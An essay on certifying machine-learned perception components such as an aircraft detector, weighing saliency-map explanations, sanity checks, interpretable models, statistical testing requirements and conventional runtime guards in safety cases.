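The best argument for component explanations comes from a text classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-back posts came from the same collection and shared this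 pattern, so the high score did not reveal that the classifier could fail elsewhere.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' better-known husky example, a classifier labelled a husky as a wolf, and LIME's map highlighted the snow behind it instead of the dog. They had trained a bad classifier on purpose, using 20 hand-picked images, although Cima and colleagues make the result sound like an accidental discovery by writing that the classifier "turned out" to use snow. The experiment therefore shows that a map can expose a strong spurious cue that researchers have planted. It's weaker evidence that maps would reveal a subtle cue in a detector trained on a large and varied dataset. Snow is also unusually easy to interpret, because anybody can recognise it and knows that it's irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog or a wolf.

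Cima and colleagues give two accounts of an aviation network that consistently took traffic cones for helicopters. In one, the error illustrates what explanation methods can identify. In the other, they write that the methods "could have helped" to understand why the network made it. This suggests that nobody had used the methods to establish the cause, and that the cone's resemblance to the R66 helicopter was a plausible guess from comparing pictures.

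Engineers could test this guess by first finding the training images that produce internal values most like those for the cone. If most of these showed the R66, the error would probably be systematic, and other triangular objects might cause it too. Next, they could cover the tip of the cone or alter its outline and see whether the helicopter score fell. Finally, they could add cones to the training data and check that the false alarms stopped without the network missing more helicopters. The explanation would be useful because engineers could use it to choose these experiments.

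Maps of correct detections can be just as informative. Cima and colleagues want them to confirm that the aircraft, not its surroundings, triggered the detection. If a detector found every aircraft in a test by responding to the clouds around them, it would score perfectly and only its maps would show the problem.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

A saliency map that highlights the aircraft may also be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

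The first, the model parameter test, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. The researchers randomise the layers either cumulatively, from the output back to the input, or one at a time. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so if the map stays the same, it wasn't explaining what the trained network had learned.

In the second, the data test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". They then train a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It can only do this by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If its maps look like those of the properly trained network, the maps can't be explaining how images relate to their correct labels.

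| Method | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Maps changed substantially, so the method passed |
| Grad-CAM | Maps changed, so the method passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Maps hardly changed when the weights were random, so the method failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM (a combination of the two above) | Failed for the same reason |
| Integrated Gradients | The values changed, but the outline of the object remained visible |

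The result for Integrated Gradients is perhaps the most worrying for an assessor who judges by eye. As the network's weights were randomized, the ranking of the pixels soon bore no relation to the original, yet people could still make out the bird in the map. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine explanation.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. This similarity is a particular danger in aircraft detection, because a lone aircraft against a clear sky may be the only thing in the tile with sharp edges, so an edge detector would highlight the aircraft too.

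Other measures of quality may not reveal the problem. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that the methods that failed the randomisation tests had done very well on other common measures. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, point to a similar conflict. The plain gradient passed the randomisation tests but didn't stand out in a separate evaluation with different measures, while Grad-CAM did well in both.

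*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the images used. If a picture contains only one object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, since there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore combines two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good method should highlight a different object for each network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

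This reply weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but an attractive map still isn't good evidence. An applicant would have to test the method on the kind of images the detector will process. For example, engineers could put an aircraft and a bird in each tile, train one network to find aircraft and another to find birds, and check that the two networks' maps differ accordingly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the two original tests to object detectors, and applicants could also follow its example.

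Passing the model parameter test also proves less than failing it. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

Even a map that depends on the network can show where the network found its evidence without showing why that evidence supports one label over another. Cima and colleagues reproduce an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which the same photograph of a dog has one map for "husky" and another for "flute". Both maps highlight much the same part of the dog.

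### Four requirements for saliency maps

Because of these problems, Cima and colleagues want applicants to set clear requirements before they choose a technique. They suggest four for saliency maps:

1. **The map depends on the model.** Maps from an untrained network should differ clearly from those of the trained one.
2. **The map depends on the data.** Maps should also differ when the network has learned from randomised data.
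3. **The map doesn't use the correct answer.** The method must not draw on the label, directly or indirectly.
4. **The map behaves sensibly on the development data.** It should be strongest around the objects and weakest elsewhere, and perhaps stronger when the network is more confident.

The first two tests come from Adebayo and colleagues. The third rules out a method that locates the aircraft independently and highlights it regardless of what the network did.

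The fourth requirement is harder to justify because it assumes the network works properly. If a detector relied on the clouds around an aircraft, a faithful map would highlight the clouds and fail the requirement. An applicant who tried several methods and kept the one with the strongest colours around the aircraft might discard the only one that had revealed the fault. When a map fails this requirement, engineers therefore need to find out whether the map or the network is faulty. One way is to first validate the method on networks known to rely on a particular cue, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with snow.

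### Why a miss is harder to explain

A missed detection is harder to explain than a false alarm because engineers have no box to examine and no high score to reduce. If the network gave a real aircraft a score of 0.05, covering parts of the image can lower the score by at most 0.05, so an occlusion map that measures these drops shows almost nothing. For a miss, it is more useful to look for changes to the image that would have raised the score.

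Engineers can make the aircraft in the image larger, increase its contrast or remove the cloud behind it until the network detects it. They can also follow the network's internal values from layer to layer. If the early layers respond to the aircraft and the later ones don't, the later layers probably discarded the signal. If no layer responds, the aircraft may have been too small or too faint from the start. The explanation is useful in practice because these two results call for different remedies.

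But engineers can do this only if they know from a label or another sensor that an aircraft was there. Otherwise they would have to explain every empty tile, and it isn't obvious what a correct map of empty sky should look like.

For tiles that really are empty, Cima and colleagues suggest finding other images that put the network in a similar internal state and confirming that it detects nothing in them either. This check could give false reassurance if engineers applied it to tiles that only seem empty. If the network always misses a certain type of aircraft, the similar images may also contain undetected aircraft of that type. Engineers should check the similar images for aircraft as well as for detections.

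### Models that are interpretable by design

The methods described so far all try to explain a network after training. Critics such as Rudin prefer models that people can understand from the start. Her argument, as Jia and colleagues summarise it, is that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. With an interpretable model, the explanation is the model, so the two can't differ.

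Jia and colleagues agree that an interpretable model is preferable if it performs about as well, but in their case it did not. They wanted to predict from 25 pieces of patient data whether a patient in intensive care would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

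| Model | Usually considered interpretable? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | No | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | No | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.808 |
| Simpler neural network | No | 0.784 |
| Random forest | No | 0.748 |

The best interpretable model would rank a pair of patients wrongly about 17% of the time, compared with 8% for the convolutional network. That is a lot of accuracy to give up for readability. But logistic regression did better than two of the opaque models and matched a third, so opacity alone doesn't make a model more accurate.

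These figures are from patient records, so they can't settle the question for images. Each input in the hospital data was a meaningful quantity, such as heart rate. A tile in Daedalean's system has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 colour values, and a linear model with a separate weight for each would be unreadable and unlikely to detect a helicopter. For images, "interpretable by design" therefore usually means a neural network with restrictions that make parts of it easier to understand.

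Prototype networks, for example, decide by how closely an image resembles typical examples that engineers can inspect. Another design encourages each filter to respond to a single part of an object, so in a helicopter detector one filter might represent the rotor and another the tail. The model in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* is designed so that people can interpret its output patch by patch. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so it meets the first of the four requirements.

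Such designs only partly close the gap. Cima and colleagues point out that a prototype network still contains an ordinary neural network, so nobody can follow its entire calculation. An engineer might see that the detector compared a cone with an R66 prototype and still not know why it scored them as similar. Even so, this would be an improvement, because the engineer would no longer have to guess at the connection to the R66.

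CoDANN II excludes models that are transparent by design from its analysis because it assumes that these simpler models couldn't reach the required performance. That assumption may well be true for detecting distant aircraft, but Daedalean had already built its product around an ordinary network. An applicant who rejects an interpretable design for this reason should have to show the assessor how it compares with the chosen model on the same images.

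### What people who work on certification think

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explanation methods and certification between January and March 2024. Many had used the methods successfully to find errors, check whether a model was plausible and understand their data. The experts disagreed about how useful the methods would be for certification. One group expected explanations to make little difference, either because performance thresholds are already sufficient or because the methods can't be robust enough for complex applications. The other group argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so it should include a tool that finds them, as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification.

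Almost all of them doubted that anyone can truly measure explainability, at least without user studies. Fresz and colleagues report that the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 recommends analysing interpretability to show that decisions depend on relevant data rather than artefacts, and that such an analysis could serve as a pass/fail criterion. The lack of an agreed measure is awkward for regulators, because two assessors could look at the same maps and reach opposite verdicts.

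Two of the experts raised the problem that certifiers normally check whether evidence meets the standard but assume that it is correct. Even an honest applicant can submit incorrect evidence if the explanation method is faulty, and different methods sometimes give different explanations of the same decision. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanations are right, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier needs enough expertise to check how the manufacturer produced them.

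The interviews are good evidence of how practitioners see the methods, but they don't measure how well the methods work. The interviewers recruited all 15 people through their own networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Still, even the supporters saw explanations as only a small part of the safety evidence.

In *Explainability First!*, Borg (2019) asks what happens when the trace from a safety requirement ends in a neural network instead of readable code. The trace could continue to the network's architecture, its weights or even individual training images. He argues that engineers must first find ways to explain why such systems are safe. This describes the gap an assessor faces well, but it doesn't establish that saliency maps or concepts can fill it.

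### Finding a fault and showing that none remains

The ventilator study is useful because Jia and colleagues place their explanations in an actual safety argument, which makes the limits of those explanations visible. They use three methods, each for a different purpose.

The first traced a prediction back to the training data. The researchers had trained two models, one with and one without data from patients who had needed a breathing tube again within 48 hours. For one test patient, only the model trained without this group was right. The researchers used influence functions to estimate which training cases had made the other model's prediction worse, and three of the 15 most harmful cases were from this group. The explanation helped to identify a possible fault in the data and led the researchers to leave the whole group out.

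The second ranked the inputs by importance. The patient's level of sedation and oxygen supply came near the top, while age, gender and ethnicity had little influence, as clinicians would expect. This supports the claim that the model relies on sensible factors. But the ranking is an average over the whole dataset, so the model could still rely on the wrong factor for a small group of patients.

The third method searched for small input changes that would reverse a prediction. For one patient, it produced three examples, two that changed five inputs and one that changed nine. Jia and colleagues take the minimum of five as a sign of robustness for that patient, but say that one case isn't enough to show that the model as a whole is robust. Even for this patient, the search might have missed a smaller change.

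Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for safety assurance but not sufficient. Their safety argument also relies on performance figures, and they leave several parts of it undeveloped, including the quality of the data and the correctness of the software. They say clinical trials will often be necessary too. The study supports using explanations as evidence for specific claims. It offers little direct support for saliency maps of aircraft because it used tables of patient data, and Jia and colleagues suggest that concept-based methods may suit images better.

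An explanation that exposes a fault can be decisive, because a single well-confirmed example is enough to show that the network needs repair. Failing to find a fault is much weaker evidence. Suppose that engineers inspect the maps of 300 randomly chosen detections and see no sign of a spurious cue. If the maps reveal such a cue every time it plays a part, the engineers can be 95% confident that it affects no more than about 1% of detections. If the maps reveal it only half the time, the limit rises to 2%:

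3 / (300 × 0.5) = 0.02.

Engineers seldom know how often their maps reveal a cue that a detector depends on, and the rate may vary by cue. They could estimate it by training detectors to depend on a flashing light, a cloud or a logo, then giving the maps to inspectors who don't know which cue is present. If the inspectors found the planted cue in only 40 of 100 cases, the assessor would know that maps showing no such cue are weak evidence that a detector doesn't depend on one.

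## Certifying a perception component through testing and system design

An applicant who explained neither the network's judgements nor the aircraft's actions could still show an assessor how the engineers chose the data, how rarely the detector failed in tests, and what protects the aircraft when it fails. On this view, certification needs neither kind of explanation if the other evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends mainly on the failure rate the authority will accept.

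### Learning assurance and the error bound

Engineers often draw the development of conventional aircraft software as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and verification going up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V in the middle for data and training, which makes a W. In the version that Cima and colleagues describe, the engineers

1. derive requirements for the data from those for the system, then collect and label images for training, validation and testing;
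2. choose the performance measures, the candidate networks and the training equipment;
3. train the candidates and use the validation images to pick the best;
4. evaluate the chosen network on the test images and study where it fails;
5. convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, and check its speed, memory use and accuracy there;
6. verify independently that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.

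Step 5 matters because engineers may store a network's weights less precisely or remove some of them to make it fast enough for an aircraft. Either change produces a slightly different network, so they can't assume that the test results from step 4 still apply.

The process is meant to justify a bound on the error for images that nobody has tested:

average error on new images < error measured in development + ε.

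The margin ε shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but it can shrink slowly. If each test image counts simply as right or wrong, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n)

for n independent test images. With 10,000 images, ε is about 0.012. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 1.5 million.

The bound holds only if the test images and the images in flight are independent samples from the same operating domain. Engineers can check part of this by comparing how often measurable conditions, such as altitude, time of day, location, brightness and contrast, occur in the data and in operation. A more powerful option is to train a separate program to recognise images from outside that domain.

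All these checks reduce an image to a much shorter description. If the descriptions differ, the data are wrong, but if they match, the images may still differ in some way the descriptions leave out. For example, a dataset could have the right mix of altitudes and brightness but contain no aircraft with its light off. Correcting the images doesn't necessarily help either. Cima and colleagues point out that a dark picture brightened to the normal level may hold less information than one taken at that level.

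The bound is also an average over the whole domain, and an average can hide a serious weakness. Say that 1% of encounters involve a small aircraft near a low sun, where the detector misses 8%, and that it misses only 0.02% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.001,

or one aircraft in a thousand, which may look acceptable. A pilot who often flies west in the evening would meet a much worse detector. Cima and colleagues recognise this problem and want engineers to measure the error separately in different parts of the domain.

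This is the general explanation of the model that Cima and colleagues claim to have. A pilot could review the images and a machine-learning specialist could review the statistics, but neither would have learned from doing so that the detector would mistake a traffic cone for a helicopter.

### The comparison with human pilots

Cima and colleagues defend their position by pointing out that authorities license pilots without being able to read their brains. People can usually give reasons for a particular decision, but they can describe how they decide in general only when they follow a precise procedure, such as a checklist. Otherwise the brain is a "black box" too, and authorities assume that training makes up for this. Cima and colleagues argue that learning assurance offers more than that.

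The comparison with human pilots is a good argument against disqualifying a component for opacity alone, because the same rule would disqualify every pilot. It is a weaker argument that learning assurance is enough.

Cima and colleagues themselves write that, over some 200,000 years, people have generally made correct decisions in situations outside their training, or have at least been able to explain their thinking. The error bound applies only within the operating domain, so it doesn't cover this ability. An assessor, being human, also has a fair idea of how people see and can guess which objects a pilot might confuse, whereas few assessors would have thought of the cone.

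Every aircraft with the same software has the same detection network, so a weakness in low sun affects the entire fleet. Pilots' weaknesses vary more, and a second pilot may notice what the first has missed.

Authorities also put safeguards around human pilots, whose reasoning cannot be inspected. Cima and colleagues mention an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, in which a simple, trusted monitor can take control from a complex function that nobody has fully verified. In one of the standard's examples, the complex function is a human pilot, and the monitor prevents the aircraft from flying into the ground. The comparison with pilots is therefore at least as good a reason to add protection around the network as to trust it.

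It is also unclear how good the human standard is. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) cites a study of railway accidents in which drivers could have avoided only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. A detector could do better than that and still miss many obstacles. The public may also expect more of machines. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold improvement would be far from enough. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and in his view 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

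### How many tests a failure rate requires

Suppose that a detector misses an aircraft with probability p in each encounter, and that the encounters are independent. The chance that it passes n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the assessor needs this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Test needed, without a single failure |
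|---|---|
| 1 in 100 encounters | 300 encounters |
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters |
| 1 in 1 million encounters | 3 million encounters |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Bloomfield and Rushby use a less demanding rule, that n hours without a failure give about a 50% chance of another n hours without one. Under that rule, testing 1,000 copies of the system at once would still take more than a century.

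A test with one miss can still rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 if it includes about 4,700 encounters. But engineers who find a miss usually want to retrain the network, and the retrained network is a different component, so its count of failure-free encounters starts again at zero.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real operation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how hard this is to achieve even for conventional software. Engineers need to know how often each situation occurs in service and sample accordingly, and using the system a lot isn't enough. They need a reliable way to tell whether each test succeeded, which for a detector means knowing about every aircraft in view, including the ones it missed. They also have to show that the future will resemble the past, but new kinds of drone could change the traffic within a few years.

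Independence is just as easy to overestimate. Thirty successive pictures of the same helicopter against the same cloud come close to being one test repeated thirty times. If 3,000 images come from 100 encounters of 30 images each, and the results within an encounter have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth only about

3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.8) ≈ 124

independent images. An applicant who treated them as 3,000 trials would claim a miss rate below 0.1%, when the evidence supports a limit of about 2.4%.

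Testing alone can therefore support a claim of one miss in a thousand, and perhaps one in a hundred thousand with a very large recorded dataset. The two sides agree that it can't support a claim anywhere near one in a billion, but they disagree about what else should support a claim that strong.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby want to minimise trust

No one can test conventional aircraft systems for a billion hours either, yet authorities certify them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in dependable computing, the difference is that engineers understand how those systems work and can therefore argue that the design has few or no faults. That argument gives the assessor confidence before the first test flight, so less testing is needed.

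Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if assessors are 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure justify predicting about 10n more, ten times as many as testing alone would justify. Engineers can therefore put a system into service in stages. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to begin. That year's experience then supports the prediction for the next year, when more aircraft are flying, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this exposes early passengers to somewhat more risk, but they consider it ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

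The argument fails at its first step for a learned perception component, because nobody can examine the component's weights and conclude that it has few faults. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge research linking groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but they think it is still some way from the understanding that assurance requires. Without prior confidence in the component, the assessor must rely on testing alone.

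They conclude that engineers should trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are runtime monitors that can intervene when necessary. Ideally, a guard is conventional software that engineers fully understand. For example, a network may fly an unmanned aircraft within a fixed block of airspace while an ordinary navigation system monitors the aircraft's position and takes over if it is about to cross the boundary. The assessor doesn't need an explanation of the network because the safety claim depends on the guard.

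This position requires the assessor to thoroughly understand the guard, the sensors it relies on and how it takes control, but the assessor doesn't need an account of how the network works.

Learning assurance might supply some of the missing confidence, since a team that follows the six steps should make fewer mistakes. But nobody has shown how to turn a well-run process into a figure such as 95% confidence that the detector has no serious faults. An assessor thinking of the cone might choose a much lower figure. Component explanations have the same limitation, because a convincing saliency map doesn't provide a probability either.

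### Guards that need to see

A guard for airspace boundaries only has to know where its own aircraft is. A guard against collisions has to know where the other aircraft are, which is what the learned component is for. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss this difficulty at length, and the protection they expect depends on where the guard gets its information:

| Arrangement | How well assured it is |
|---|---|
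| Learned perception with no guard | Not assured |
| Conventional guard that checks actions but uses the same learned perception | Not assured, because an object that perception misses is missing for the guard too |
| Conventional guard that checks actions and uses the combined output of two different learned perception systems | Weakly assured |
| Conventional emergency backup with its own simple sensing | Assured, but its interventions may be crude or too frequent |
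| The last two combined | Assured by the backup, which should need to act less often |

The combined arrangement resembles that of a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe limits and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a car, the main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup can't classify objects, so it brakes hard at the last moment. A cautious layer between the two, which also detects only an unknown obstacle, could have changed lanes earlier.

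For Daedalean's detector, TCAS is a backup of this kind, but only for traffic that carries the right equipment. Radar with conventional processing could cover other traffic, but its weight, power use and price may be too much for a small aircraft. Without radar, the aircraft that most need a backup would have none free of machine learning for detecting traffic that lacks the equipment.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and urge engineers to pursue "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". But they add that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard that checks such a component may have to use AI too. Their longer report lists explanations, along with diversity and narrower operating domains, among the ways to reduce the trust that such a guard needs. Their approach therefore leaves some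 room for explaining perception.

Cima and colleagues had already raised harder objections, aimed at the ASTM standard. They describe a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it is too far off course, if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network, or if the camera images look unlike the training data. This works because stopping is usually safe on the ground, though not in the path of a landing aircraft. There is no equivalent in the air, where an unnecessary avoidance manoeuvre may create a new danger.

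They also argue that a monitor able to recognise every missed aircraft would be at least as complex as the detector. Engineers would then probably get a more reliable system by improving the detector directly. Even a perfect monitor only reveals failures, so if the detector fails every few minutes, the pilot will know but still have no working detector.

These objections count heavily against monitors as a general substitute for a good component, but less against a simple monitor for a few known hazards. Cima and colleagues themselves consider one such monitor, a check for unfamiliar images, essential because the error bound doesn't hold outside the operating domain. The check only has to detect that the camera is facing the sun, or that part of the sky has too little contrast to expect a detection. It doesn't have to find aircraft that the detector missed. Measuring contrast separately in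 each part of the image helps, because an image can have normal contrast overall but too little in one corner.

The remaining disagreement is about how much a separate guard should reduce the assurance required of the network. Bloomfield and Rushby would let a well-assured guard support the safety claim, so that the network needs little assurance. Cima and colleagues want a high assurance level for the network, tracker and monitor together, with no reduction for adding a separate guard. EASA's current guidance is closer to Cima and colleagues' position. That position also seems more realistic for an aircraft detector without a conventional guard, since nothing else can support the safety claim.

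### When the detector and the monitor fail together

Redundancy can reduce risk enormously if the failures are independent. Take a detector that misses 1 aircraft in 1,000 and a monitor that fails to notice 1% of those misses. The chance that an aircraft gets past both is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 10 in a million encounters. Confirming that figure with a direct test of the complete system would take 300,000 encounters without a joint failure. Testing the two parts separately looks much cheaper.

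The saving disappears if something causes both to fail. Let 5% of the misses have a cause that always defeats the monitor as well, such as haze that hides the aircraft without making the image look unusual. The monitor still fails on 1% of the other misses, so the chance becomes

0.001 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0000595.

That is about 60 in a million, six times the first estimate. Even a monitor that caught every miss not caused by the haze would only reduce this to 50 in a million, so the engineers have to find the haze.

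Engineers may not find a cause of failure shared by the detector and its monitor by testing the monitor. The monitor's performance matters only when the detector misses something, which happens about three times in 3,000 encounters. If 5% of misses have the shared cause, the engineers would need about 60 misses, from 60,000 encounters, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They could create misses artificially, but would probably create the kinds they had already thought of.

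Bloomfield and Rushby go further and say there is no feasible way to validate that failures are independent, and no strong reason to believe they are. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and different networks may all fail on them. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless taxi, which dragged her for several yards. Two perception systems from different companies could easily both lack training examples of that. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combining different systems usually improves reliability, but doubt that anyone can say by how much in a particular case.

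Component explanations could help engineers identify a specific cause that would make the detector and its backup fail together. Neither testing nor redundancy provides this, and a system explanation couldn't reveal such a cause. For example, saliency maps might show that both networks relied on the aircraft's flashing light, which engineers could then test. They wouldn't need to interpret either network completely, and confirming one shared cause would be enough to reject the figure of 10 in a million.

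### A monitor with readable rules

Salvi, Weiss and Trapp built the readable monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* without looking inside the perception component. They ran a widely used object detector, YOLOv5x6, on images from BDD100k, a large collection of real driving images. For each image, they recorded whether the detector missed anything, along with the weather, road type, time of day, and measures of brightness, contrast, clarity and blur.

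A learning program then grouped similar conditions and attached a rule to each group. The groups are fuzzy sets, so an image can belong to a group to some degree. Each group has a typical example that people can view, and its rule has the form "if conditions resemble this example, expect the detector to be reliable" (or unreliable). The program can also keep learning from single images, which helps when engineers retrain the detector.

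After training on 6,127 images, the program had ten groups and predicted unreliable perception in two of them. One covered city streets on clear nights with very low brightness and contrast. The other covered city streets on overcast days with particular values of brightness, contrast and clearness. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the detector's operating domain.

The night rule makes immediate sense. The daytime rule is harder to use because a driver cannot know that the contrast score is 3.284, and because other groups of daytime city streets counted as reliable. Both rules give the conditions in which misses are common, but not the features the detector relies on or fails to find. An assessor could use the rules to limit where the car may drive, or to demand more tests in those conditions.

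Salvi and colleagues also put the results into a safety case for one hazard, a stopped car ahead. Within the approved conditions, they calculate a miss rate of about 0.23 per image. They assume a stopped car every 500 metres, a speed of 40 km/h and ten images per second, which gives a stopped car in about 0.0022 of images. If every miss caused a crash, the rate would be

0.23 × 0.0022 × 1 ≈ 0.0005 per image,

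or about 18 crashes an hour. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because in their scenario the tracker loses a car only after nine misses in a row, and it takes another five to cause a crash. If the misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. But successive images show the same car in the same light, and Cima and colleagues warn that errors tend to persist where training data were scarce or the task is hard. The true figure lies somewhere between a crash every few minutes and almost none, a range too wide for an assessor to use.

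As protection, the monitor did badly. Salvi and colleagues tested it on new images within the approved conditions and compared it with four alternatives, one of which raised alarms at random. These are the results for hazardous misses, as shares of all images:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes (a simple statistical model) | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
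| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The readable monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, but it seldom interrupted the car without good reason. The neural network caught most of them by raising alarms so often that three out of four images got a false one. These figures contradict the abstract's claim that the readable monitor increases safety more than other monitors do. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to having already confined the detector to conditions where it works reliably, which left little to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because random alarms caught some hazardous misses in the same conditions. However, the test set had only about 11 such misses, so the ranking could change with more data.

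The results were similar for ordinary misses. About 41% of the images contained at least one, and the fuzzy monitor flagged roughly 4% of those images.

### The train, its perception system and the learned component

Thomas and Conrad describe a rail engineering method by Tonk and colleagues (2023) for deciding which evidence belongs at each of three levels: the whole train, the systems that use machine learning (such as the perception system), and the learned software component itself. A perception system may contain several learned components along with maps, conventional sensors and monitors.

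At the level of the train, engineers set safety goals, such as recognising dangerous objects in the space the train will pass through and avoiding unjustified emergency braking. From these they work out how reliable the perception system has to be. A German project on driverless regional trains, safe.trAIn, considers a 1% chance of failure on demand appropriate, meaning one failure for every hundred obstacles that the system needs to detect. If an obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, this comes to

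0.01 / 10,000 = 0.000001

missed obstacles per hour. The obstacle rate is invented, but the example shows why a modest target for perception can be compatible with a much stricter one for the train. By the 3/p rule, 300 independent encounters without a failure are enough to support the 1% target, which is entirely practical. Other studies of driverless trains have arrived at different targets, so the figure isn't settled.

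Thomas and Conrad explain why some familiar component-level tests lose their value for neural networks. Software engineers normally check that their tests have run every part of the code, since a part that never ran may hide a fault. In a typical neural network, almost any image sends data through nearly all of the code, so one randomly chosen image could achieve excellent coverage without revealing any faults.

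One proposal is to divide the operating domain into many small ones, each with its own requirements, training data and tests. This makes it harder for a good average to hide poor performance in particular conditions, but it requires many tests. Four kinds of weather, three of lighting, five backgrounds and three sizes of object make 180 combinations. Testing each on 300 encounters would take 54,000 encounters, and some combinations may be too rare to find. The division also helps only with differences that somebody thought to include. If the categories don't separate aircraft with their lights on from aircraft with them off, a detector that depends on the light could pass in every combination.

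Thomas and Conrad expect the component to reach only a low level of safety integrity even with careful work on data and testing, too low for most safety-critical uses. The perception system therefore has to reach the required level by pairing learned components with conventional ones, running dissimilar networks in parallel, monitoring them, and checking their output against maps and the train's position.

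This division of labour gives an applicant the best chance of doing without a complete explanation of the network, because the train's design can lower the demands on perception until testing can show that the network meets them. Thomas and Conrad still propose using explanation methods to identify which parts of a network fulfil each detailed requirement, although they don't demonstrate this. The safety argument in safe.trAIn has five pillars: suitable processes, redundancy, testing, monitoring, and a sufficient understanding of what causes the system to behave as it does.

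## Judging a safety case that offers system explanations in place of component evidence

Suppose an applicant submits an aircraft detector like Daedalean's with test results, a detailed log and a readable reason for every alert, but no evidence of how the network recognises aircraft. The applicant argues that the log and the reasons make up for this gap. Safety engineers would call that a substitution. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) describes substitution as turning a claim about one object into a claim about an equivalent object, which a side claim has to justify.

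Many substitutions in a safety case are harmless. Engineers who test a network on a desktop computer and claim the result for the version on the aircraft assume that both versions give the same detections. They can check this by running the same images through both. Replacing "the detector finds aircraft reliably" with "the system explains its alerts accurately" assumes that the explanations would look different if the detector were unreliable, which is often untrue. For example, a detector that relies on an aircraft's flashing light could produce the same log as one that recognises shapes.

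*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) describes a way of reviewing safety cases in which people look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine the argument. One defeater is that the detector may depend on an aircraft's lights. The applicant can remove this doubt by testing aircraft with their lights off or by examining the network, but not by improving the log.

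### The York argument pattern

Applicants who want to argue about interpretability directly can start from a template. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide an argument pattern from the University of York, which is a reusable outline with blanks to fill in for a particular system. The top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. The applicant states what people need to interpret, what kind of understanding they need and in what context, and then supports three further claims:

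- The method is right, because it gives the kind of explanation that the top claim calls for and is faithful enough to the model.
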